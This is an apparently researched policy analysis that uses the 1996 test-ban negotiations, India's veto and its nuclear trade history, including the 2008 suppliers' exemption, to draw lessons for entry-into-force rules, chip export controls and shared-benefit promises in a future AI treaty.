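On 28 May Ramaker circulated a complete draft. The treaty would take effect once it had been ratified by all 37 states due to host a primary seismic station or a laboratory for analysing radioactive traces. India was one of them. Ramaker later said he had meant the list as a placeholder, but Russia, China and Pakistan soon endorsed it.

Ghose rejected the draft on 20 June. She criticised its narrow scope and weak language on disarmament, and for the first time also based India's refusal on national security. She said that countries around India were continuing their weapons programmes, so India would accept no restraint on its own capability.

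The same day, Ramaker offered a compromise. The 37 ratifications would remain the main condition, but if some were still missing after five years, 75 ratifications from any states would be enough. The treaty would then take effect automatically unless a state that had ratified it asked for a conference, which could decide by a two-thirds majority to go ahead. A state that feared a rival outside the treaty could postpone its own obligations. India, the United States, Israel and Japan showed interest. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan rejected it immediately.

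On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the monitoring network, which would have taken it off the list. At a meeting that evening, Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose answered that it was no longer a colony. British scientists, who had worked hard to persuade states to join the network, regretted that a rule promoted by their own government had driven India out.

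Two days later Ramaker produced a different list. Its 44 states were the Conference's members on 18 June that had power or research reactors, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. India was on this list too and could not remove itself. In *STATEMENT RE* (1996), an account to parliament that August, the Indian foreign minister, Gujral, complained that the clause had appeared suddenly, after India had announced its refusal and withdrawn its stations. His complaint was fair about the new list, but the May draft had already made the treaty's entry into force depend on India.

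Others could still have softened the rule. At the end of June, after President Clinton had spoken to Prime Minister John Major, the British government told Weston to be more flexible. By then Ramaker was finishing his text, and the United States soon began urging everyone not to change it. But in August the United States agreed to reopen the text for China, which wanted inspections to require at least 30 votes in the treaty's executive council.

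On 8 August India offered its own amendment, under which the treaty would take effect after any 65 ratifications. India no longer tied the entry-into-force clause to a disarmament timetable, but nobody reopened the text. India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, later said that India would have let the treaty go forward, though without signing it, if the clause in the draft treaty had not tried to impose obligations on India.

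### The veto in Geneva and the vote in New York

India used its veto in stages. On 16 August it stopped the test-ban committee from adopting the treaty or attaching it to the committee's report. The full Conference accepted the report without the treaty on 20 August. According to the United Nations' *MANY COUNTRIES, DESPITE CONCERNS, COULD ACCEPT DRAFT TEST-BAN TREATY, DISARMAMENT CONFERENCE TOLD* (1996), Ghose said that India would not let the text go to the General Assembly in any form. On 22 August India, supported by Iran, blocked even the report from being sent on.

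Just before the meeting closed, the Belgian ambassador, while thanking his colleagues, asked the Conference to issue the draft treaty as an official document. The Conference's president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Within hours, Australia asked for a meeting of the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. More than two-thirds of the UN's members co-sponsored the resolution to adopt the treaty, so India had no realistic chance of amending it.

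The Assembly voted on 10 September. Only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against, and five states abstained. Ghose said that India would never sign, "not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force while it contained the clause on the 44 states.

India's veto in Geneva therefore delayed the treaty's adoption by less than three weeks. The Assembly could adopt a text and open it for signature, but it could not bring the treaty into force, because the treaty still required the 44 ratifications. That requirement has now kept it from taking effect for thirty years.

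Bypassing the Conference had drawbacks. Russia and China voted for the treaty but refused to co-sponsor the resolution because they did not want to endorse the way it had been moved out of the Conference. At a press conference after the vote, Ghose asked how states could negotiate in good faith in a consensus body if the majority could take the matter elsewhere (United Nations, *PRESS CONFERENCE SPONSORED BY INDIA*, 1996). The Conference has not produced a treaty since, although later disputes are much of the reason.

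### Why India refused

Indian diplomats said they were defending disarmament and national security, but their critics saw this as an excuse. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to maintain its nuclear option. Pakistan's ambassador accused India of hypocrisy.

India had supported a test ban for forty years, and other non-aligned states shared its complaints about the text. Yet in 1994 India had been ready to accept a ban without a disarmament timetable. Johnson also reports that in 1996 the Indian delegation would not work with other non-aligned states on stronger disarmament language for the treaty's preamble. A government that mainly wanted such language would probably have helped, although Ghose did say nuclear powers ignored non-binding promises.

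National security does not explain the timing very well. In March 1996 India told the Conference that it did not consider nuclear weapons essential to its security, but by June it was refusing the treaty on security grounds. China had tested again on 8 June, but it had been testing since 1964. The bigger change was in Delhi, where an election had produced a weak coalition.

Mistry argues that strong Indian governments were able to accept nuclear restraint, as in 1963 and 1994, while weak ones backed away from it, as in 1967–68 and 1996. Four episodes are too few to prove much, but by 1996 the treaty had become very unpopular in the Indian press, and no party wanted to appear soft. Opinion had been less rigid in 1994. In a poll of the Indian elite that year, 33 per cent wanted India to have nuclear weapons openly, and 57 per cent preferred to keep the option without using it. More than half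 of the second group would have given up the option if the nuclear powers had accepted a timetable for disarmament.

India's later actions are the best evidence that it wanted to be able to test. In December 1995 the New York Times had already reported signs of preparations for a test. According to later accounts, Atal Bihari Vajpayee authorised tests when he became prime minister in May 1996, but lost a confidence vote before they could take place. He returned to power in March 1998, and India tested two months later. That September he told the UN that India was ready to bring talks on joining the treaty to a "successful conclusion" within a year. The treaty still had no disarmament timetable, still allowed laboratory tests and still named India, but India had now tested.

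This explains India's refusal to sign better than it explains the veto. The government that cast the veto did not conduct a nuclear test, and it said it would have stood aside if the treaty could have taken effect without India. If the treaty had required only a set number of ratifications, from any states, India would probably still have refused to sign but would not have blocked it in Geneva.

### The test ban today

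The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts 188 signatures. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the Vienna organisation that runs the monitoring network. Of the 44 required states, 35 have ratified and nine are missing:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but never ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999.
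- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted to match the United States. It remains a signatory.

In practice, states have mostly obeyed the ban. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but no other state has openly exploded a nuclear device since the treaty opened for signature. The treaty is only part of the reason, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing several years earlier. Its influence is easier to see in the case of China, which carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996, as the negotiations were ending, and began a moratorium the next day.

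The monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. In 2006, when the network was only about 60 per cent complete, 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first test, which was small. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes legal effect, and very small explosions might go undetected. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding difficulties also threaten the monitoring work.

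Both weaknesses matter more now that the informal ban is under strain. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny. In early 2026 the US government alleged that China had set off a very small explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association considers the seismic data inconclusive. As of early October 2026, Trump had not carried out his threat to test "on an equal basis".

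India still opposes the treaty and still does not test nuclear weapons. In *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025), the delegation said it had voted against a paragraph on the CTBT and described India's testing moratorium as "unilateral and voluntary". It also objected that moratoria on making nuclear material for weapons are voluntary, reversible and impossible to verify, although India's own promise not to test is also voluntary and reversible.

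### The odds of unanimous ratification

If each government again has an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting a treaty, the chance that all *n* required states ratify is 0.95 to the power *n*.

| States that must all ratify | Chance that they do |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 44 | 10% |

A rule requiring all 44 states to ratify would have an even chance of success only if each state were more than 98 per cent likely to do so. Under the American idea of requiring 95 per cent of a list, 42 of the 44 would be enough, and the chance of success would rise from 10 per cent to 62 per cent.

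In practice, states' decisions depend on one another. Pakistan waits for India, Egypt and Iran watch Israel, and many diplomats expect China to follow the United States. If each state had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying and all 44 made the same choice, the chance of success would also be 95 per cent. But refusals also come in groups. Nine ratifications are missing, and if states decided independently at these odds, the chance of nine or more missing would be below one in a thousand.

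The negotiators chose the 44 states to capture governments with nuclear programmes, which had the most to lose from a ban, so 95 per cent was far too high an estimate for several of them. Requiring all 44 to ratify may have lowered the odds further, because under such a rule each holdout gives the others an excuse to wait, and a state gains little by ratifying early.

### What a 65-state rule would have changed

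Only eight states had ratified the treaty by January 1998, but 148 had by the end of 2008. The 65th ratification came in the second half of 2000. Under India's proposed rule, the ban would therefore have entered into force in the first half of 2001, after the treaty's 180-day wait following the last required ratification.

Ramaker's June compromise would probably have brought the treaty into force in 2002. More than 75 states had ratified by late 2001, so the treaty could have taken effect the next year unless one of them had demanded a conference and a third of those voting had objected. None of the stricter rules would have brought it into force. Sweden's rule required 40 states, including the United States and China, neither of which has ratified. The British formula required eight particular states, six of which have either not ratified or withdrawn their ratification. Even the 95 per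 cent rule, applied to the final list, would be seven ratifications short.

Any rule that required all five nuclear powers to ratify would therefore have gone unmet even if India had signed in 1996. India's refusal did keep Pakistan out and may have made other governments more cautious. But it is hard to blame India for the US Senate's vote, which depended mainly on whether the United States could detect cheating and keep its warheads reliable without tests.

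A treaty in force since 2001 would have bound Britain, France and Russia, but not the United States, China or India. Inspectors could have sought access to Russia's test site, but not to China's at Lop Nur. Russia also could not have left as easily as it did in 2023, because it would have had to give six months' notice and state what extraordinary events justified its departure.

Johnson thinks that flexible rules put pressure on reluctant powers to join once a treaty is in force, and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Clinton administration got through the Senate by arguing that Americans would otherwise lose posts and influence. The same pressure might have worked for the test ban, but the Senate's objections to that treaty went deeper. A 65-state rule would have produced a useful treaty among most of the world's states, though probably not a universal one.

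### Choosing the rule for an AI treaty

The best rule for when a treaty takes effect depends on what the treaty does. An agreement on reporting AI incidents could take effect after any 30 or 40 ratifications, because reports from those countries would be useful even if others sent none. The same rule would work badly for a training cap, because 40 states with no frontier developers could bring it into force.

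A treaty setting a cap near today's frontier should therefore require the United States and China to join before it takes effect and, if possible, no other state. Also requiring Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would cut the chance of success from 90 per cent to about 74 per cent in the simple calculation above. Separate export agreements could secure their help with the chip supply without letting any of them block the treaty.

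India is the harder case, because a low cap would need its participation within a few years. George Perkovich, an American specialist on Indian nuclear policy, warned negotiators in June 1996 that it was "self defeating" to make a treaty depend on a state that was unlikely to join. An AI treaty could instead start without India and have its members review the limits when cheaper training makes outsiders more dangerous. Ramaker's deferral clause might help, because a government worried about Indian competition could suspend some of its obligations until India joined, without stopping other states from going ahead.

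The waiting periods would have to be much shorter than in 1996. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, reaching a given capability after five years would take less than half a per cent of the original computation, so a training cap that took five years to ratify would be far too loose by the time it took effect. Provisional application could avoid some of this delay. States could start registering chips and reporting incidents when they signed, and leave more intrusive inspections until the treaty was in force.

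A long wait to enter into force would also damage an AI treaty more than it has damaged the test ban. By 1996 the nuclear powers had already learned most of what they could from tests, so they gave up fairly little by stopping. Companies that train AI models still expect to gain a great deal from the next training run, so few would respect an unratified cap for thirty years.

India stopped hosting monitoring stations after Britain and others had turned hosting one into a sign of commitment to the treaty. If an AI treaty made its entry into force depend on states that ran incident-reporting offices or admitted inspectors, a government with doubts about the treaty might close its office. Keeping technical cooperation open to states that have not decided whether to join would be safer.

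India can agree with a rule's purpose without accepting its text. In November 2025 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make decisions to use nuclear weapons. It then abstained on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems, partly because it objected to stigmatising a whole technology.

India's veto in 1996 did not win it better terms. India got no timetable for disarmament, no wider ban and no change to the clause it objected to most, and it could have kept its freedom to test simply by not signing. China did get the inspection rule changed in August, because other governments believed the change would secure China's signature. By then India had said it would not sign, and the nuclear powers saw little reason to make concessions to it.

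## Whether denying technology changes a state that refuses

In September 2008, twelve years after India rejected the test ban, the nuclear powers made it a large concession when the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members could sell India reactors and uranium again. India kept its bombs and still had not joined the NPT or signed the test ban, and it had tested five more devices since rejecting the ban. Some of the exporters that changed the rule had refused to deal with India for more than thirty years.

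Plans to enforce an AI treaty also depend on refusing to sell chips to states that stay out, so the long refusal to sell India nuclear technology is a relevant precedent. It clearly held back India's nuclear power stations, but its effect on India's weapons is much harder to find.

### The 1974 explosion and the suppliers' response

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The plutonium probably came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied as aid and that used American heavy water. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Canada cut off virtually all nuclear assistance four days later, halting work on a power reactor and a heavy-water plant. The United States continued to fuel two American-built reactors at Tarapur for several years, but stopped after a 1978 law barred nuclear exports to countries that did not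 open all their nuclear sites to inspectors.

The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger, then US secretary of state, secretly brought the main nuclear exporters together. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France had refused to sign the NPT and feared seeming to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves, so Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus.

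The first guidelines were therefore fairly weak. They asked exporters to show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and listed goods that they should sell only under inspection. George Vest, an American official, judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons by itself. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and resumed only after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In 1992 it adopted a stricter rule that required states the NPT did not recognise as nuclear powers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors before they could buy most nuclear goods.

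India's 1974 nuclear test may have changed other countries more than the suppliers' response changed India. O'Mahoney (2020) points out that Italy, Japan and South Korea, which had held out against the NPT, ratified it within two years of the test. All three were American allies, and Washington could threaten their security as well as their fuel supply, whereas it had much less to take away from India.

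### What isolation cost India

India finished the abandoned Rajasthan reactor without Canada, and it began operating in 1981. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*, the first Rajasthan reactor, built by Canada, became the model for later ones that inspectors could not visit. India also lost its first fuel supplier for Tarapur, but France took over in 1982, and China and Russia later supplied fuel too.

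India was slow to build nuclear weapons after its 1974 test, though probably not because of the embargo. *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Sarkar, 2012) cites a British assessment, written ten days after the test, that India could build a weapon within six to twelve months. India did not begin a weapons programme until about 1988. It already had its own uranium and a plant for separating plutonium, so the delay looks more like a political choice than the result of a shortage of parts.

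Nuclear electricity generation suffered much more. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008) found that India's main type of reactor ran at 80 per cent of capacity in 2002–03 but only 50 per cent in 2007–08, because of a uranium shortage. The audit put the lost output at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, more than these reactors had produced in all of 2006–07. It was worth 59.9 billion rupees, or about $1.4 billion at the time.

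The auditors blamed Indian planners for this. India had enough uranium in the ground to run a much larger set of reactors for forty years, but new mines opened late, and more than 93,000 tonnes of ore were waiting to be processed in March 2007. Officials had also sought approval for four new reactors although they knew fuel would be short. With normal access to the world market, India could have imported uranium to make up for these mistakes.

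*Non-Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2009), a government answer to the Lok Sabha, lists 17 reactors, of which 11 ran below their best level because they depended on Indian uranium. The three that were running on imported fuel operated at full capacity. In 2008–09, one imported-fuel reactor at Tarapur reached 96 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for a new reactor at Kaiga using domestic fuel.

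This shortage gave India a reason to negotiate. The Asian Age's *SOS on uranium fuel supply* (2008) reported that in May 2008 the head of the state company that runs the reactors publicly urged the government to conclude its nuclear deal with the United States. But nuclear power supplied only about 3 per cent of India's electricity, so the government could hold out for good terms.

### The sanctions of 1998

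The United States imposed much broader sanctions after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. American law required the president to end most aid, military sales and government-backed export credit, to oppose non-humanitarian loans from bodies such as the World Bank, and to restrict sales of sensitive technology. After Pakistan also tested, the UN Security Council asked both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and join the NPT and the test ban.

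These sanctions lasted three years and four months but began to weaken within nine weeks. Congress exempted farm credit in July 1998 to protect American wheat growers, who sold a lot to Pakistan. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Clinton waived further restrictions that November and again in 1999. President Bush lifted the rest on 22 September 2001. His government had hinted for months that it wanted better relations with India, and after the attacks of 11 September it also needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

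The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) used an economic model to estimate that sanctions cost India $320 million, less than 0.1 per cent of its economy, and the United States $161 million. India's government put the cost to India in 1998 at $1.5 billion, but the Indian economy still grew by 5.6 per cent that year. American companies told the commission that foreign customers increasingly saw them as unreliable. Other governments expressed some support for the sanctions, but the U.S. Department of Commerce noted that none had adopted similar controls on technology with both civilian and military uses.

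India joined neither treaty. When the sanctions ended, its finance minister said that apart from some defence supplies they "had no meaning" for the economy, according to Wagner's *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan*. The minister had an obvious interest in saying so, but the American estimates broadly support his claim.

The threat of sanctions may have worked better than the sanctions did. In late 1995, American diplomats pressed India to stop preparing for a nuclear test, and it did, while its economy was still recovering from a balance-of-payments crisis. But the threat delayed the test by less than two and a half years.

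### Three countries that gave up the option

South Africa, Brazil and Argentina also faced restrictions on nuclear trade. The restrictions first encouraged each country to make its own nuclear material, but all three eventually accepted full inspection.

The United States stopped supplying highly enriched uranium for South Africa's research reactor in the 1970s. South Africa enriched its own uranium and built six bombs, which it decided to dismantle in 1989, according to Asterisk. By then Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. A new president, F. W. de Klerk, was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid and wanted to end his country's isolation. Some historians add that the white government did not want a black-led one to inherit the bombs.

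International sanctions helped make isolation damaging for South Africa, but most concerned apartheid and would have remained if the government had given up only its nuclear weapons. Pressure seems to have mattered most once the security reasons for the bomb had weakened.

Argentina and Brazil never built a nuclear bomb, but each developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection, partly in response to American limits on fuel and technology. Civilian governments returned in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and their presidents began visiting each other's sensitive nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's facilities. They then also accepted international inspection, and joined the NPT later in the decade.

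Both countries were short of money and wanted better access to foreign technology, so outside pressure helped here too. But the two governments could also trust each other enough to stop competing, and had not fought a major war with each other in the twentieth century. Both kept their enrichment plants, which made the bargain easier to accept at home.

India had no comparable opening. It had fought wars with both China and Pakistan, China was a recognised nuclear power, and no regional agreement committed all three to disarm. An AI treaty might face the same difficulty, because an Indian government would find it much easier to accept limits that also visibly held back China.

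### What India gave for the 2008 exemption

In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would seek full civil nuclear trade between their countries. Bush had to persuade Congress to change American law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group to waive its 1992 rule. The group based its decision on a list of Indian commitments, some much newer than others (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008).

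| India's commitment | How much it changed |
|---|---|
| Separate civil from military sites and open the civil ones to inspectors | Inspectors would cover 14 of 22 power reactors, up from six |
| Give inspectors wider powers at civil sites | New, but with no effect on military sites |
| Follow the suppliers' export rules | A firmer promise from a country that had exported little |
| Keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states without it | Restated existing policy |
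| Continue its testing moratorium and support a treaty to end production of bomb material | Restated existing policy |

The plan left out eight power reactors, the enrichment plants, the experimental breeder reactors and most reprocessing. India would also decide whether each future reactor was civil or military. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* notes that the Indian foreign minister's statement of 5 September 2008 contained no new commitments, although several governments said it had persuaded them.

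In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted trade to stop if India tested another nuclear weapon, and wanted to ban sales of the most sensitive technology. India insisted on a "clean" exemption, without such conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, the last holdouts gave in after three days of American pressure. The final text requires members to consult if there is a problem, but they can cut off trade collectively only by consensus. Individual suppliers can still stop selling, and American law requires the United States to do so after a test unless the president intervenes.

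### A reward for refusing, or a partial success?

Critics thought the exemption gave India the benefits of the NPT without its duties. Kimball, in *Unfinished Business for the NSG*, called it a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" and argued that imported fuel would let India save its scarce uranium for weapons. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, expected that it would become harder to persuade India to sign the test ban or stop making bomb material.

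Singh's government called the exemption the end of the "technology denial regime" against India, in the *Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*, published by Outlook India. Other supporters saw it as a practical way to apply at least some of the rules to a country that would never disarm alone. The Heritage Foundation's *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* described it as a milestone in an ongoing process that would later include membership of the main export-control groups.

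India gained what it wanted. Its nuclear output between April and September 2010 was 23 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *Uranium imports boost Indian reactor output*, which attributes the rise to both imports and new domestic supply. France, Russia and Kazakhstan quickly signed deals to sell India fuel or reactors. The United States had done most to end the embargo, but American companies had still not begun nuclear trade with India by mid-2012, mainly because an Indian law made suppliers liable for accidents.

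Inspectors gained as well, because India carried out its separation plan and brought the wider inspection powers into force in 2014. But the Permanent Mission of India said in November 2025 that India recognised no inspection duties beyond those two agreements. India still rejects the test ban and continues to make material for bombs, as Squassoni feared.

Kimball's point about uranium is harder to judge. Outside estimates of India's arsenal rose from 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025. Pakistan's arsenal grew at about the same pace without an exemption, so imported fuel is unlikely to be the main explanation, though it may have made India's buildup cheaper.

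The damage to the rules seems to have been moderate. No country has left the NPT to seek a deal like India's. In 2011 the suppliers barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the treaty, and India protested that this went back on the 2008 bargain, The Hindu reported. But China sold Pakistan more reactors, citing an older agreement that many other suppliers doubted. American officials found it hard to object after arranging an exception for India.

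On balance, the exemption looks like a modest success for inspection, but the suppliers conceded a lot for it. They gave up most of their leverage at once and left their largest demands for later, when they had much less to offer. They also treated India as a special case because it was a big market and a possible counterweight to China. Pakistan received no such waiver, and a smaller country that refused an AI treaty should not expect one either.

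### The membership that India still lacks

The exemption let India buy nuclear goods but gave it no vote on the rules. India applied to join the suppliers' group in May 2016, and the United States supported it. China objected that India had not signed the NPT, and wanted members to agree first on criteria for admitting states that hadn't. Several other members also had doubts. The criteria would also have to cover Pakistan, which had applied a few days after India.

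Ten years later, India is still outside the group. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists 48 members. The group decides by consensus, which Kissinger had promised in order to bring France in, and this lets China keep India out. If India joined, it could block Pakistan's entry and any collective decision to cut off supplies to India. India has joined three other export-control groups, on missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials, none of which includes China.

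These entries suggest that India objects less to export controls than to rules that other countries make without it. It might accept strict rules on AI chips if it had a vote on them, but existing suppliers would be reluctant to give a new member the power to block enforcement.

### Chips by country tier

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put India in its second tier, had a different purpose from the nuclear embargo. The United States and 18 close allies were in the top tier, with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes were in the bottom tier, where exports were largely forbidden. About 120 countries shared India's tier, including Israel, Switzerland and Poland.

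Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Governments that signed security agreements could double this, and companies that met American security standards had separate, larger allowances. By the calculation Scher and colleagues use, 50,000 H100s in one place could perform 10^26 operations in just over three weeks. The cap would therefore not have kept India from attempting a training run as large as any in 2025, though it would have limited how many companies and laboratories could use such chips at once.

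India had not refused any AI agreement, so the rule was not a punishment for refusal. Most of its requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Four months was too little time to show whether buyers would have accepted the security conditions or looked for other suppliers. The reversal did show that India's place in the American system could change with a presidential election.

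### Models that a government can switch off

The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models affected foreign users much faster than any limit on chips could have. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the US government required the company by letter to get a licence before exporting Fable or Mythos or giving any foreign person access to them. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards.

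Two weeks after Anthropic suspended both models, the US government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. Foreign users had been without it for almost three weeks, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent the time making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests.

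Washington was dealing with a security problem at an American company and asked nothing of India. A change in Indian policy would not have restored Indian users' access, and no Indian ministry had a part in the decision. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether withdrawing models would persuade a state to sign a treaty. It does give every foreign government a reason to keep a backup, which would make a later threat of withdrawal less effective.

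### Compliance, substitutes or another supplier

A buyer is most likely to comply when a supplier asks for something specific and can deliver what it offers. The Emirati technology group G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that G42 is now helping to build a supercomputer in India with American Cerebras chips and Emirati money. India's rules will govern the data. But giving up one company's equipment is a much smaller step than admitting foreign inspectors or renouncing a whole line of research.

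Building a substitute at home takes longer than buying the technology, and the result is often less independent of foreign suppliers than it looks. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India the powerful Cray supercomputer it wanted. India set up a public centre to build its own, and in 1991 it unveiled the PARAM 8000, which used processors from Britain. In 1993 American pressure stopped Russia from transferring rocket-engine technology to India, which did not successfully fly a comparable engine of its own until 2014.

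An Indian AI programme would have a similar problem today, because it would depend on imported chips. Joshi cites research finding that Nvidia supplied graphics processors for 52 per cent of the AI infrastructure projects tracked worldwide, and concludes that complete self-reliance is unrealistic for most nations. If the main chip suppliers all refused to sell, India would probably need well over a decade to develop a substitute.

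Turning to China would be quicker, especially for software, since India could download freely available Chinese models. American controls could push Brazil and Indonesia towards Chinese hardware, since they have fewer security reasons than India to avoid it. However, China needs many of its best chips at home.

China may also become a less dependable supplier. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites or apps. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases. A Brazilian bank could keep using a Chinese model it had already downloaded, but might not be able to get later ones.

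The nuclear record suggests that unity among supplier states matters more than how strict their rules are. France supplied fuel for Tarapur in place of the United States, and Japanese and European companies were ready to replace American exporters in 1998. If the United States and China enforced an AI treaty together, a state that refused to join would have no comparable supplier. While they compete for customers, each has a reason to sell to countries that the other refuses to supply.

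### Where the nuclear lesson fails

Reactors need new fuel regularly, so a uranium embargo hurts for as long as it lasts. AI technology has several components that a supplier can withhold, and they work very differently.

| What the supplier withholds | When the buyer feels it | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Within a few years, as stocks run out | The reactor and its design |
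| AI chips | Gradually, as others buy better ones | Every chip already delivered |
| Access to a model on foreign servers | At once | Only its earlier results |
| A model the buyer has downloaded | Not until it needs a newer one | A complete, working copy |

Chips are the closest match to nuclear material, because officials can count and track them. Model weights are more like the Canadian reactor design that India copied after 1974, but a country that copies a reactor design still needs uranium and years of construction. Someone with a copied model can run it on existing computers the same day, and no supplier can recall it or know how many copies exist.

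Timing matters more for AI controls than it did for nuclear ones. Nuclear suppliers could still restrict India's electricity supply thirty years after its first nuclear test, but an AI embargo that began after a dangerous model had leaked would come too late to have most of its effect.

Partial inspection, as in India's 2008 nuclear deal, would also be less reassuring for AI. Suppliers could sell India chips only for data centres open to inspectors, while India kept a few military ones closed. Because India imports all its advanced chips, inspectors might cover more of its computing power than they do of its uranium. But India could copy a model from an inspected data centre to a closed one in minutes, whereas uranium in an inspected reactor stays where inspectors can account for it. To prevent such copying, inspectors would have to check what each training run produced and where it went,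 which is more than India has allowed at its reactors.

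## Whether promises of shared benefits are kept

A state that joined an AI treaty would probably accept limits at once and receive most of its compensation over the following years. If the leading states lost interest in paying, the state would already have opened its data centres to inspectors and given up its larger training runs. Non-nuclear states took a similar risk when they joined the NPT. Two decades later, when rich countries wanted to ban ozone-destroying chemicals, India and China insisted on money before they would agree.

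### What the non-aligned states asked for

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee, including India, Brazil, Mexico and Egypt, wanted the nuclear powers to give something up as well. In September 1965 the eight wrote that such a treaty should come with, or lead to, tangible steps to stop the arms race and reduce stockpiles.

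Two months later the General Assembly backed them in resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (UN General Assembly, 1966), which called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. No state voted against it, perhaps because each could interpret "balance" as it liked.

The identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that the superpowers presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico proposed an article obliging the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to nuclear tests and weapons production, and the elimination of their stockpiles. Article VI of the final treaty kept Mexico's phrase "in good faith" but dropped its list of measures. Members must "pursue" negotiations but need not finish them. The words "at an early date" apply only to ending the arms race, not to disarmament.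 The duty also falls on "each of the Parties", so every nuclear power can blame the others for the lack of progress.

Article IV, on peaceful use, recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Countries "in a position to do so" must also help develop civil uses, especially in poorer regions. The article sets no sum or timetable, and exporters decide for themselves what is possible.

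The non-nuclear states did obtain one provision with real force. The superpowers had wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but after objections from Italy and others, they agreed that members would decide 25 years after it took effect whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

### What they received

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the main programme that helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. It suggests a share of the cost for each member but cannot make anyone pay. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* describes Canada's C$3.93 million for 2026 as a "voluntary assessed contribution".

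The fund's target for 2024 was €96 million. According to the IAEA, 111 of its 177 members paid their full share or more, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. The fund still reached 95 per cent of its target, presumably because the largest contributors paid. Including other contributions, the IAEA had €135.4 million to help 151 countries and territories, an average of about €900,000 each. Most of the work concerned health, nutrition and farming.

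Donors have therefore kept this promise, at a modest level. But the programme is not much of a reward for joining the NPT, because India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined and can still take part as members of the agency.

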